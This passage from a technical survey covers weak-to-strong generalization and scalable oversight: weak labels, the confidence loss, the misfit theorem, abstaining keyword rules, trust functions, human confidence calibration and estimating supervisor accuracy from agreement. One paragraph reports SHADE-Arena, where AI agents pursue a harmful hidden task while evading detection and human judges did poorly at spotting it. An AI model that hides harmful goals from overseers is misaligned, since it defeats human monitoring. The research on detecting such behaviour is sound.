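*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes a similar experiment with models as supervisors. The researchers trained 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, each on labels from a model of about 1 billion parameters in the same family. The task was to predict which answers people would find more helpful or more harmless. For roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, the student did not beat its supervisor. After that, its accuracy rose above the supervisor's and eventually leveled off and fluctuated.

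Both experiments vary the amount of pretraining and hold the architecture fixed, except for the smallest version of RoBERTa. One uses keyword rules as the supervisor and the other uses a language model, so together they are some of the best evidence that findings carry over between the settings. However, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned all of RoBERTa, while the checkpoint study trained only a linear classifier on each model's frozen activations. Any advantage of the later checkpoints in that study therefore had to come from pretraining. A linear classifier's accuracy at detecting the concept from a checkpoint was a good predictor of the student's later performance, and a better one than the checkpoint's pretraining loss. For Pythia on harmlessness, the R² for classifier accuracy was about 0.90.

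Burns and colleagues got some of the same benefit by briefly training reward models to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers before training them on weak labels. This extra step used no information about which answers people preferred. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Some of the answers may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have contained hints about quality.

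A student can also represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. On some of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels scored 72 percent using the original large model's activations, and 78 percent after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels scored 82 percent. Training on the flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to read out. The classifier was noticeably more accurate than the model's own output, although it still needed true labels for training.

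### The same accuracy with different mistakes

Burns and colleagues also tested whether the type of mistake matters when the number of mistakes stays the same. In one experiment, supervisor and student were linear classifiers that judged answers to science questions using activations from a mid-sized language model. The supervisor used only some of those numbers and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. They compared three sets of labels:

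- **The supervisor's own labels.** The student hardly improved on them, and agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right.
- **True labels flipped at random, to the same accuracy.** The student became substantially more accurate than its labels.
- **A supervisor's labels with random errors added.** The student's accuracy came close to the supervisor's accuracy before the errors were added to its labels.

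In the last case, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as expected if it can average out only the errors it cannot predict.

The first case does not fit easily with the account by Shin and colleagues. A classifier that ignores part of the input fits their definition of a weak supervisor exactly, and in their artificial data a student with such a supervisor did gain. One likely reason for the difference is that many of their examples contained nothing the supervisor could use, so its labels there were no better than chance. The science questions did not divide so cleanly into examples the supervisor could use and examples it could not. Apparently, a student does not always gain when its supervisor overlooks information that the student has.

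In a second experiment, on the language tasks themselves, Burns and colleagues started with true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real small model's accuracy. Depending on the version, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest examples, the shortest examples, those on which a large model trained on true labels was least confident, or those on which it was most confidently correct. PGR varied widely between versions.

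The type of mistake also affected how the student progressed during training. With a small model's real mistakes, the student often generalized well for a while and then began to learn the mistakes. This happened much faster when the mistakes were on the longest examples. With random mistakes, the student often kept improving throughout. The length-based mistakes are the most similar in these experiments to a keyword rule's mistakes, because a simple property of the text determines which labels are wrong.

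In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding a sentence to every question that stated the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the model's opinion. Average PGR dropped from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence term, their most effective change to training on language tasks, average PGR dropped from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the student still made real gains on several tasks.

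### The confidence loss

The confidence term is meant to let a student keep an answer it is sure of when the label says otherwise. The full training loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, hardened answer).

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probabilities move away from a target. The hardened answer is the student's prediction converted to 0 or 1. Burns and colleagues set the cutoff for each training batch so that exactly half the predictions became 1, since their tasks had two equally common classes. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

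The two terms are equivalent to training on a single blended target:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × hardened answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives a film review a 0.3 probability of being favorable and the student gives it 0.8, which is above the cutoff. Plain training would pull the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student keeps its answer and becomes slightly more confident. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, which lowers the student's confidence but still favors its original answer.

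The confidence loss significantly reduced agreement with the supervisor, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. In a few settings, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, which on these two-class tasks means the student corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. The confidence loss also reduced the drift during training. But it reinforces the student's confident errors along with its correct answers, which may be why it did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students.

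Several other ways of discouraging imitation did not work in preliminary tests. Penalizing large weights more heavily and updating only a small part of the model brought no significant improvement. Adding random errors to the labels made them harder to copy, especially early in training, but did not improve the student's final performance.

One of these negative results bears on the expansion theory. Burns and colleagues had the student rephrase each example and added a penalty for answering the two versions differently. This should have helped if paraphrases connected examples the supervisor labeled wrongly to examples it labeled correctly, but they saw no improvement on the datasets they tried. We would expect this result if a small language model gives the same wrong answer to every paraphrase. The evidence is weak, though, because they did not tune the method carefully.

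### The misfit theorem

Copying less is useful only if the student's disagreements are corrections rather than new mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found conditions under which disagreement guarantees a gain. Their theorem is about predicting numbers. Let y be the true value for an example, w the weak label and s the student's prediction, and let E stand for the average over all examples. Then

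E[(s − y)²] ≤ E[(w − y)²] − E[(s − w)²].

The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem assumes that the student has the smallest squared error on the weak labels among all the functions it could have learned. It also assumes that those functions form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set, and that the set contains the true function.

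The proof treats functions as points in space and measures distance by average squared difference. The student is then the projection of the weak labels onto the set, that is, the point in the set closest to them. Because the set is convex and contains the truth, it also contains every point on the line from the student to the truth. Moving a small fraction t along that line therefore cannot bring us closer to the weak labels:

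E[(s + t(y − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²].

Expanding the left side, cancelling and dividing by t gives

2E[(y − s)(s − w)] + tE[(y − s)²] ≥ 0.

As t shrinks to zero, only the first term remains, so E[(y − s)(s − w)] cannot be negative. The supervisor's error can be written as

E[(w − y)²] = E[(s − y)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(y − s)(s − w)],

and dropping the last term gives the theorem. Geometrically, the weak labels, the student and the truth form a triangle whose angle at the student is at least 90 degrees.

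Suppose four paraphrases of a favorable review each have a true score of 1, and a rule gives three of them 1 and the fourth 0. The rule's mean squared error is 0.25. A student that has to give all four the same score fits the rule's labels best by scoring them all 0.75. Its misfit, the mean squared difference from those labels, is then 0.1875, and its error against the true scores is 0.0625, which is exactly the rule's error minus the misfit. The student is more accurate than the rule because it has to score paraphrases alike, and their true scores are the same.

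The theorem allows labels from rules because it places no conditions on the supervisor. The labels can be ones and zeros from a single rule or probabilities from a label model. If the rules abstain on some examples, the theorem can still apply to the examples they label, but it gives no guarantee for the rest.

The conditions on the student are more restrictive:

- **Convexity.** A linear model on frozen embeddings meets this condition. A fully fine-tuned RoBERTa generally does not, since averaging the outputs of two such networks need not give a function that a third could represent.
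- **Containing the truth.** No real end model is likely to meet this exactly. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version that allows for a small mismatch and a limited number of training examples, at the cost of extra error terms.
- **Squared loss.** Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy instead. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to a broad family of losses that covers this case. It also relaxes convexity by combining k strong models, with an additional error that vanishes as k grows.

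If the student can copy a rule exactly, the misfit is zero and the theorem guarantees only that the student is no worse than the rule. The expansion theory has the same limit for the student that used word counts.

In experiments on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was close to the misfit. They suggest subtracting each supervisor's misfit from its error and choosing the supervisor with the lowest result. Measuring those errors requires true labels, but it can be done before training on the task at full scale.

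Yao and colleagues prove a complementary limit for classification. The student's error can be lower than the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. The student must therefore disagree with the supervisor to improve on it, but training on weak labels tends to reduce that disagreement.

### Theories of overtraining

The misfit theorem assumes that the student fits its labels as closely as it can, so it cannot explain why stopping training earlier often helps. A very flexible network can nearly copy its labels, in which case the theorem guarantees almost no gain. More recent theory covers what happens during training, before the student reaches its closest fit.

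Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study simple two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. The supervisor is narrow and makes mistakes only because of its limited size, and the student is infinitely wide. During training, the student picks up different components of the supervisor's function at different speeds. After time t, it has learned a share

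1 − e^(−ψt)

of each component, where ψ is larger for components that are easier to learn.

Suppose the true pattern has ψ = 1 and the supervisor's mistakes have ψ = 0.1. At t = 3, the student has learned 95 percent of the true pattern but only 26 percent of the mistakes. At t = 30, it has learned nearly all of the true pattern and 95 percent of the mistakes, and with unlimited training it reproduces the supervisor.

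At best, the student's error in this model is the square of the supervisor's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. A supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. When the target combines simple and complex patterns, the best time to stop training can differ between them, so the student may do worse than this.

Stopping early works here because the student learns the supervisor's mistakes more slowly than the truth. A keyword rule could well reverse that order, because its mistakes follow from a very simple pattern. That would fit the results for the lightly pretrained versions of RoBERTa, which learned the weak labels first, and there would then be no good moment to stop.

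*From Linear to Nonlinear* also finds that when training data is plentiful, the gain appears early in training, when the student fits the correctly labeled examples but its overall training loss is still large. In the paper's experiments, accuracy then often declined and settled at about the supervisor's level or lower. Early stopping is not strictly necessary for a gain in this theory, because the theory assumes a limited set of training examples rather than an endless supply of new ones.

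In other theories, overtraining makes the student forget what it learned before. In the model of *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student already has a difficult skill from pretraining and learns an easier, specialized one from the supervisor. Too much training on the supervisor's labels can make it forget the difficult skill. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can learn to use a feature that was latent after pretraining without losing its other features, if training stops at the right time and enough of the network is reserved for those other features. The supervisor's errors limit how precisely the student can learn the latent feature.

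*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* explains both the early gain and the later limit. In its theory, pretraining starts the student close enough to the truth that training moves it closer despite the wrong labels. The supervisor's systematic bias determines how close the student is guaranteed to get. A randomly initialized student never gets near enough for this to happen, and in the hard tasks the theory considers, it would fail even with true labels.

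### Imitation saliency

The first of the two weaknesses that Burns and colleagues describe in their analogy, which they call imitation saliency, is that a superhuman model may imitate human errors more easily than today's large models imitate the errors of small ones. Their finding that larger students copied fewer errors adds to this concern, because it means results with small supervisors may be too optimistic.

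A keyword rule may be a better test of this problem because a language model can represent it easily. This is an inference from separate results, since no published experiment seems to have compared a rule and a small model of equal accuracy as supervisors of the same student. The student that used word counts copied its rule perfectly, and length-based mistakes, which also follow a simple pattern, spread to the student faster than a small model's mistakes did.

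If so, the benchmark results with rules are fairly encouraging. RoBERTa could easily have represented the keywords in the film reviews, yet it recovered 73 percent of the gap between the label model and the ceiling. But it had help from clean validation labels, and its early resistance to the rules doesn't last.

Rules also make it possible to vary how easy the supervisor is to copy. Researchers could train one student on full reviews and another on the same reviews with the keywords deleted, using identical labels for both. The difference in how many mistakes the two students copy would show how much the copying depends on access to the keywords. This experiment would be harder with a small language model as the supervisor, because there is no simple way to delete whatever the model used. The X-ray task from the Snorkel project is already an extreme case, because the rules were applied to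 reports that the student never received.

Human errors are a concern only partly because they are easy to represent. They also tend to involve meaning, as when people accept a confident, plausible answer that is false. A model trained on human writing might already represent "what a person would believe here" as a concept, and it could apply that concept to questions unlike any in the training set. A keyword rule has no beliefs to represent, so an experiment with rules can test whether a student copies mistakes that are easy to copy, but not how it would treat human mistakes.

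### Pretraining leakage

The second weakness is pretraining leakage, which means that today's models have already learned from text written by people who can do the tasks. For example, simple science questions almost certainly appear in some form in GPT-4's training data.

To test for this, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. The students were linear classifiers on the frozen activations of DINO models, which learn from images without category labels. AlexNet labeled 40,000 ImageNet images, and the researchers tested the students on another 10,000.

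| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so a student can improve on its supervisor without having seen the task's labels in pretraining. As with BERT and the small network on film reviews, the student with the higher ceiling was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of its gap.

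The DINO model was pretrained without labels, but the ability it was tested on is still one that people ordinarily have. People took the photographs and chose the categories, and objects that people find worth naming tend to look distinct. The result leaves open whether weak labels could bring out an ability that no person has.

The rule experiments with RoBERTa share this weakness. The ones on census tables probably avoid it, but only because the student has no pretrained knowledge for the labels to bring out. A closer equivalent of the AlexNet experiment would use simple programs to label images for a DINO model.

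## Rules that abstain

A keyword rule can mislead a student only about the examples it labels. The "boring" rule abstains on any review without that word, as its author can see from one line of code. The small models in OpenAI's experiments labeled every example, including those where they could only guess. People who judge superhuman work can decline to answer, but that helps only if they know when their judgment is unreliable.

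Abstention shows only where a rule applies, not where it is right. A rule triggered by "boring" still labels "never boring", wrongly. Abstention helps because the person who writes the rule usually chooses a trigger they expect to be reliable. The theorem about uncovered examples in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* also applies to a language model that abstains when its confidence is low. But someone has to choose the confidence threshold, and the model may be confident and wrong.

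### How to score an abstention

PGR depends on the supervisor's accuracy, which has no single value when the supervisor labels only some of the examples. Suppose a set of rules labels 300 of 1,000 documents, 255 of them correctly. A student trained on those labels scores 80 percent on all 1,000, and its strong ceiling is 90 percent.

| Treatment of the 700 unlabeled documents | Rules' accuracy | Student's PGR |
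|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 85.0% | −1.00 |
| Count each as a coin flip | 60.5% | 0.66 |
| Count each as an error | 25.5% | 0.84 |

The student scores lower than the rules in the first row and higher in the other two. Another option is to give every unlabeled document the most common class. If 70 percent of those 700 documents belong to that class, the rules score 74.5 percent, which is below the student's score, but if 80 percent do, the rules score 81.5 percent, which is above it.

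The choice matters just as much with real data. The rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" labels about 6 percent of the film reviews and is right on roughly 83 percent of those. The student with SentenceBERT embeddings scored 81.8 percent on all reviews, with a ceiling of 89.4 percent. If we score the rule only on the reviews it labels, the PGR is about −0.2. If we count the unlabeled reviews as coin flips, the rule scores about 52 percent and the PGR is 0.80.

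Leaving out the unlabeled documents is unfair to the student, because it compares the rules' accuracy on documents their author chose with the student's accuracy on everything. Counting abstentions as errors is unfair to the rules, since even guessing would do better. Coin flips are reasonable if someone has to decide about every document, but they let a student earn a high PGR just by filling gaps. It is more informative to score the covered and uncovered documents separately. Consider two students that both score 80 percent overall:

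| | Covered (300) | Uncovered (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.0% | no label |
| Student A | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| Student B | 80.0% | 80.0% |

Student A has corrected some of the rules' mistakes. Student B is less accurate than the rules on the documents they labeled, and appears to succeed only because of the documents they skipped. OpenAI's small model labeled every example, so the effect OpenAI measured could not have come from skipped examples, and only Student A shows that effect.

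The way abstentions are scored probably accounts for part of RoBERTa's high PGR on AGNews. MeTaL's 62.27 percent accuracy includes guesses on the 31 percent of examples where no rule voted. If a quarter of those guesses were right, as expected by chance with four topics, MeTaL was right on about 79 percent of the other examples. Using 79 percent as the supervisor's accuracy lowers the PGR from 0.84 to about 0.63.

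### Keeping only the confident labels

The simplest way to make a small model abstain is to discard the labels it is least sure of. Burns and colleagues trained the strong student on only the 5 to 20 percent of examples in each class on which the weak supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60 percent accurate, but stopped helping once they were about 70 to 80 percent accurate. The pattern was the same for language tasks and chess puzzles, although the researchers describe these tests as preliminary and not carefully tuned.

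The supervisors were typically well calibrated, so the filter should have removed many wrong labels, and poor confidence estimates probably don't explain the result. A more likely reason is that the filter also removed useful examples, as the strictest filters did in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* When the original labels are already fairly good, cleaning them helps the student less, but the filter still discards at least 80 percent of the data. The student then has to work out the hard cases mostly from easy ones.

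### Training on easy examples

Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. It resembles learning from a rule that is always right but abstains on anything difficult. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which rates each puzzle by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and a human player. Puzzles that strong players fail to solve get high ratings, on the same Elo scale as the players.

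The researchers trained models on the correct moves for puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. They mostly used 50,000 puzzles per cutoff. On the full range of test puzzles, the trained models beat the same models without this training. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher, well above the training range. But on puzzles rated above 2000, the training didn't help and sometimes made the models slightly worse.

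Before training on the puzzles, the models were a demanding baseline, since their pretraining data included games by players rated 1800 or higher. The puzzle ratings are also imperfect, because they apply to the whole sequence of moves, while the models had to find only the first. Even so, every training label was correct, so wrong labels cannot explain why training on easy puzzles failed to improve performance on the hardest.

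The results for language tasks were better. Burns and colleagues rated an example's difficulty by the size of the smallest model that, along with every larger model, got it right. They then trained students on correctly labeled examples, varying the maximum difficulty but keeping the number of examples the same. Accuracy generally rose as they included harder examples, but large models trained only on easy ones often did well too. In another test, they ranked questions by having GPT-4 compare the difficulty of pairs, and students trained on the easiest 30 or 50 percent generalized well. They warn that GPT-4's rankings may be noisy, which would have put some hard questions in the easy set.

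Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

The formula estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is 2 points higher has an 88 percent chance. The researchers sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group and tested them on the others. Models improved less as the difference in difficulty between the training and test groups grew, and at large differences they sometimes did worse than before training.

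People would not divide the questions this way, so the result may be less discouraging for human supervision than it sounds. Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little relation to what is hard for models. Questions at any one human level were spread fairly evenly across the ten groups. If people labeled only the questions they found easy, they would probably still label many that are hard for a model, so the student would not have to generalize as far. Kordi and colleagues think such mixing may have led earlier studies to overestimate easy-to-hard generalization, but it could help human supervision. It would not help with tasks that are hard for both people and models.

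The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, as in the chess experiment. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested models on longer procedures than those in their training data, such as five-step plans after training on three-step ones. Every method except ordinary fine-tuning improved performance on the hard cases. The best was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model tries several answers and training favors the better ones. Accuracy still fell as the procedures became more complex.

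### Learning which labels to trust

A supervisor's stated confidence is only one guide to which labels are right. *Trust Functions*, by Arda Uzunoğlu, Alvin Zhang and Daniel Khashabi, takes the guide from inside the supervisor. A trust function is a small neural network that reads the weak model's activations at the last word or symbol of its answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The method has three steps:

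1. Run the weak model on a source dataset that has true labels, mark each of its answers right or wrong, and train the trust function to predict the marks.
2. Run the weak model on a target dataset without true labels, and score its answers with the trust function.
3. Keep the answers with the highest scores and train the strong student on them.

The table shows some of the results as accuracies in percent. Within each row, all the trained students had the same number of training examples.

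| Task | Supervisor → student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Most confident weak labels | Most trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | OLMo2-1B (43.1) → OLMo2-13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | Qwen3-0.6B (52.6) → Qwen3-14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B (4.3) → Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
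| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B (28.5) → OLMo2-13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B (6.9) → Qwen3-14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Choosing labels by confidence was often no better than choosing at random, which fits what Burns and colleagues found for moderately accurate labels. The trust function did better in every row. For the first pair, it nearly matched true labels, while randomly chosen weak labels barely improved the student.

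Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "recovery" rather than PGR. Recovery is the share of the improvement from training on true labels that a method achieves, measured from the student's accuracy before training. For the first pair, it is 12 percent with random labels and 96 percent with trusted ones. PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy instead, and would be 0.83 and 0.99. The student would already have a PGR of 0.81 before training on any weak labels, so recovery is the better measure here of what the labels contributed. The zeros for chess mostly reflect formatting, since the original models often failed to write a valid move.

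In the last row, the student trained on trusted labels beat the one trained on true labels. When the researchers kept the selected puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official answers, the student scored 43.6 percent, almost the same as before, so most of the gain came from which puzzles the trust function selected. It tended to select easier puzzles, but a random set with the same mix of difficulty produced only 35.9 percent, so something else about the selection must have helped.

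Learning a trust function requires true labels, though not for the target task. The trust function for multiple-choice questions was trained on about 100,000 labeled questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and then scored answers on five other benchmarks. Smaller training sets can work less well. In chess, the function's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one) was 0.76 after training on 100 examples, 0.84 after 1,000 and 0.96 after 50,000.

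The source and target tasks also have to be similar. A function trained on one mathematics benchmark and applied to a harder one had an AUC of 0.83, but only about 69 percent of the answers it selected were correct. A function trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.556, where 0.5 is chance.

True labels had another role in these experiments. For the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers counted how many of the supervisor's answers on the target data were correct, and kept that many examples, up to a limit of 2,000. They also propose setting the cutoff with a small labeled sample from the target task. If the sample contains n answers above the cutoff, then with probability 1 − δ,

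true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

If 3 percent of 500 such answers are wrong and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8.5 percent. Someone would need to check those 500 answers correctly, which may be impossible when the work is beyond human ability.

The student can also select which weak labels to use. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) trained a strong model to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. The model trained on its own answer when the estimate was above 0.8, and otherwise on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, PGR rose from 0.45 to 0.71 on science questions and from 0.18 to 0.41 on yes-or-no reading questions. The training also used true labels from another dataset.

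For superhuman work, the labeled source data would have to come from tasks that people can grade, so the trust function would have to generalize from easy tasks to hard ones. The move to harder mathematics is a modest test of this, but people could still check every answer. A keyword rule needs neither labeled data nor a trust function to abstain, because its author decided in advance where it applies.

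### Whether people know when to decline

People are arguably more like rules than like small models, because they can abstain. A reviewer who doesn't understand a million lines of code can say so, and the developers can leave that example out of training. This works only if reviewers are more accurate when they are more confident, even on work that is too hard for them. Otherwise, discarding their least confident judgments wouldn't reduce the share of errors in the rest.

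In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked 420 people to answer questions that AI mostly answers better than people do, including questions about graduate-level science, long reading passages and transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants. Each person gave an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On 952 test questions, the majority answer was right 49.9 percent of the time, compared with 68.9 percent for GPT-5-mini.

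People's confidence was off by about 16 percentage points on average. For example, someone with a gap of that size might be right 54 percent of the time when 70 percent confident. Xu and colleagues also report a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who always states 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. The people scored 0.253, so their ratings, taken at face value, predicted their accuracy no better than a constant 50 percent would have.

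The ratings did contain some information. After Xu and colleagues adjusted them using 634 other questions with known answers, the Brier score improved to 0.222 and the average gap fell to about 4 points. Such an adjustment can't be fitted on work that nobody can grade, though one fitted on easier work might carry over. GPT-5-mini's own confidence was no better calibrated before adjustment, with an average gap of 18 points, so letting a small model decide when to abstain would not necessarily work better.

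Xu and colleagues then tried using confidence to choose between the human and AI answers. On 8.9 percent of questions, the people were right and the AI was wrong, so perfect choices would have raised accuracy from 68.9 to 77.8 percent. The best method reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small to establish reliably. The researchers attributed much of the shortfall to the AI's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers, so the result doesn't show that human confidence alone was at fault.

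One set of transcripts came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents try to carry out a harmful hidden task without getting caught. People judged whether the assistant's behavior was suspicious, which is the kind of judgment safety researchers most want from them. Their majority answer was right only 42.2 percent of the time. About two thirds of the full set of transcripts were deceptive, so always answering "yes" would have been much more accurate, and developers would have been better off without the human judgments here.

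The participants were not experts and had to answer every question. Specialists who could decline might choose their cases better. But the participants had more help than an unaided reviewer, because they could search the internet and use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

People who doubt their own judgment may also defer to the AI instead of declining. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that human evaluators who lack expertise in the subject are more likely to defer inappropriately when they believe the system knows more than they do. Xu and colleagues saw signs of this on questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. Showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model had been right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it had been wrong. In training, deference would be worse than abstention because it would turn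 the model's mistakes into labels that appear to come from people.

Some experts may be able to give a partial answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider tasks that span several fields, where no single person can identify the right answer but a specialist can rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart failure. The researchers use such judgments both to evaluate AI systems and to improve them.

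Experts can help measure a model's accuracy by ruling out answers. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, it will pick the ruled-out option a third of the time. If it does so on 10 percent of all questions, its error rate is about 30 percent. But experts may rule out the most obviously wrong option, which a capable model rarely picks, and the estimated error rate would then be too low. The experts also have to be right about what they rule out, though that is easier than knowing the answer.

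## Several known sources and one supervisor

Each vote behind a rule-based pseudolabel comes from a program that people can read. If a student model misclassifies a film review as negative, its developers can look for the rule responsible. In the usual weak-to-strong experiment, every label comes from one small model, so there are no separate votes to examine.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this search systematic in *Understanding Programmatic Weak Supervision via Source-aware Influence Function* (2022). When a label model averages the votes, the student's training loss splits into one term for each combination of example, rule and class. Suppose two of three rules call a review negative and one calls it positive. The pseudolabel is two-thirds negative, and each rule accounts for a third of it. The method estimates how the student's error on some other review would change if one term were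 removed from training. Across 13 datasets, it identified rules' wrong votes 9 to 37 percent better than the alternatives. The method needs some correct labels, because someone has to know that the student's answer was wrong.

Researchers can also estimate how accurate separate sources are without correct labels, by measuring how often the sources agree, provided they make their mistakes independently.

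### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The label model in *Fast and Three-rious*, named FlyingSquid, estimates accuracy from groups of three sources. Write each vote v and the true label Y as +1 or −1. The accuracy of source i, on a scale where guessing scores 0, is

aᵢ = E[vᵢY] = 2 × (share correct) − 1.

A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a = 0.8. Nobody can calculate this directly, because Y is unknown. But anyone can calculate the average product of two sources' votes, Eᵢⱼ = E[vᵢvⱼ], which is the share of examples on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Since Y² is always 1,

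vᵢvⱼ = (vᵢY)(vⱼY).

If the two sources' mistakes are independent, the average of this product equals the product of the averages, so Eᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. Three sources give three such equations, and solving them for the first source gives

a₁ = √(E₁₂ × E₁₃ / E₂₃).

Take three sources that are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, so that their values of a are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. They agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of examples, which makes E₁₂ = 0.48, E₁₃ = 0.32 and E₂₃ = 0.24. Then

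a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = √0.64 = 0.8,

which corresponds to 90 percent. The same calculation recovers the other two accuracies. It used only the votes.

The method assumes that the sources' errors are independent once the true label is known. The simple equation also requires each source to be about equally accurate on both classes. The square root does not determine the sign, because sources that were right 10, 20 and 30 percent of the time would agree exactly as often as these three. FlyingSquid therefore assumes that the sources are better than chance on average.

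Real rules also abstain, and FlyingSquid handles this by representing each source with two variables, set so that an abstention favors neither class. When its developers replaced abstentions with random votes, performance fell by 25.6 points. With more than three sources, FlyingSquid takes the mean or median of the estimates from all suitable triplets. Using one random triplet per source instead lowered performance by 23.8 points on average.

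### When one source copies another

Now suppose that the second source copies the first. Both are right 80 percent of the time, and an independent third source is right 70 percent of the time. The copied pair always agrees, so E₁₂ = 1, while E₁₃ and E₂₃ are both 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The method gives

a₁ = √(1 × 0.24 / 0.24) = 1,

and the same for a₂. It reports that both sources are right 100 percent of the time. It also underrates the honest third source, at 62 percent instead of 70. A label model that used these estimates would follow the pair with complete confidence, including on the fifth of examples where both are wrong. Partial copying does damage too. If the second source copied the first on a random half of the examples and judged the rest independently, the estimate for each would be 91 percent.

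Nothing in these three agreement rates reveals the problem, but a fourth source could. If it is independent and right 90 percent of the time, the triplet of the first, third and fourth sources gives √(0.24 × 0.48 / 0.32) = 0.6 for the first source. That is an accuracy of 80 percent, which contradicts the earlier estimate of 100 percent. Someone would still have to work out which triplet to trust.

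That is easier when the sources are programs. Two rules that both search for "boring" obviously depend on each other. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe three ways to find such dependencies: users can declare them, an algorithm can learn them from the votes, or software can infer them from the rules' source code. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (2019) learns them from the votes without true labels. According to the survey, its method exploits sparsity, meaning that most sources don't depend directly on each other. That assumption is plausible for keyword rules but would be a poor one for supervisors who all share a blind spot.

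Modeling every suspected dependency is also risky. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) found in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* that including too many dependencies can cause substantial error, even when the chosen structure seems sensible.

### Shared mistakes among supervisors

With a single supervisor, there is no agreement to measure. Adding a second gives one equation with two unknowns, so an E₁₂ of 0.48 could come from sources that are right 90 and 80 percent of the time, or 98 and 75 percent. Asking the same supervisor twice doesn't help much, because a mistaken belief will produce the same answer both times, as if one source had copied the other. Three supervisors are enough for the triplet method, but only if their mistakes are independent.

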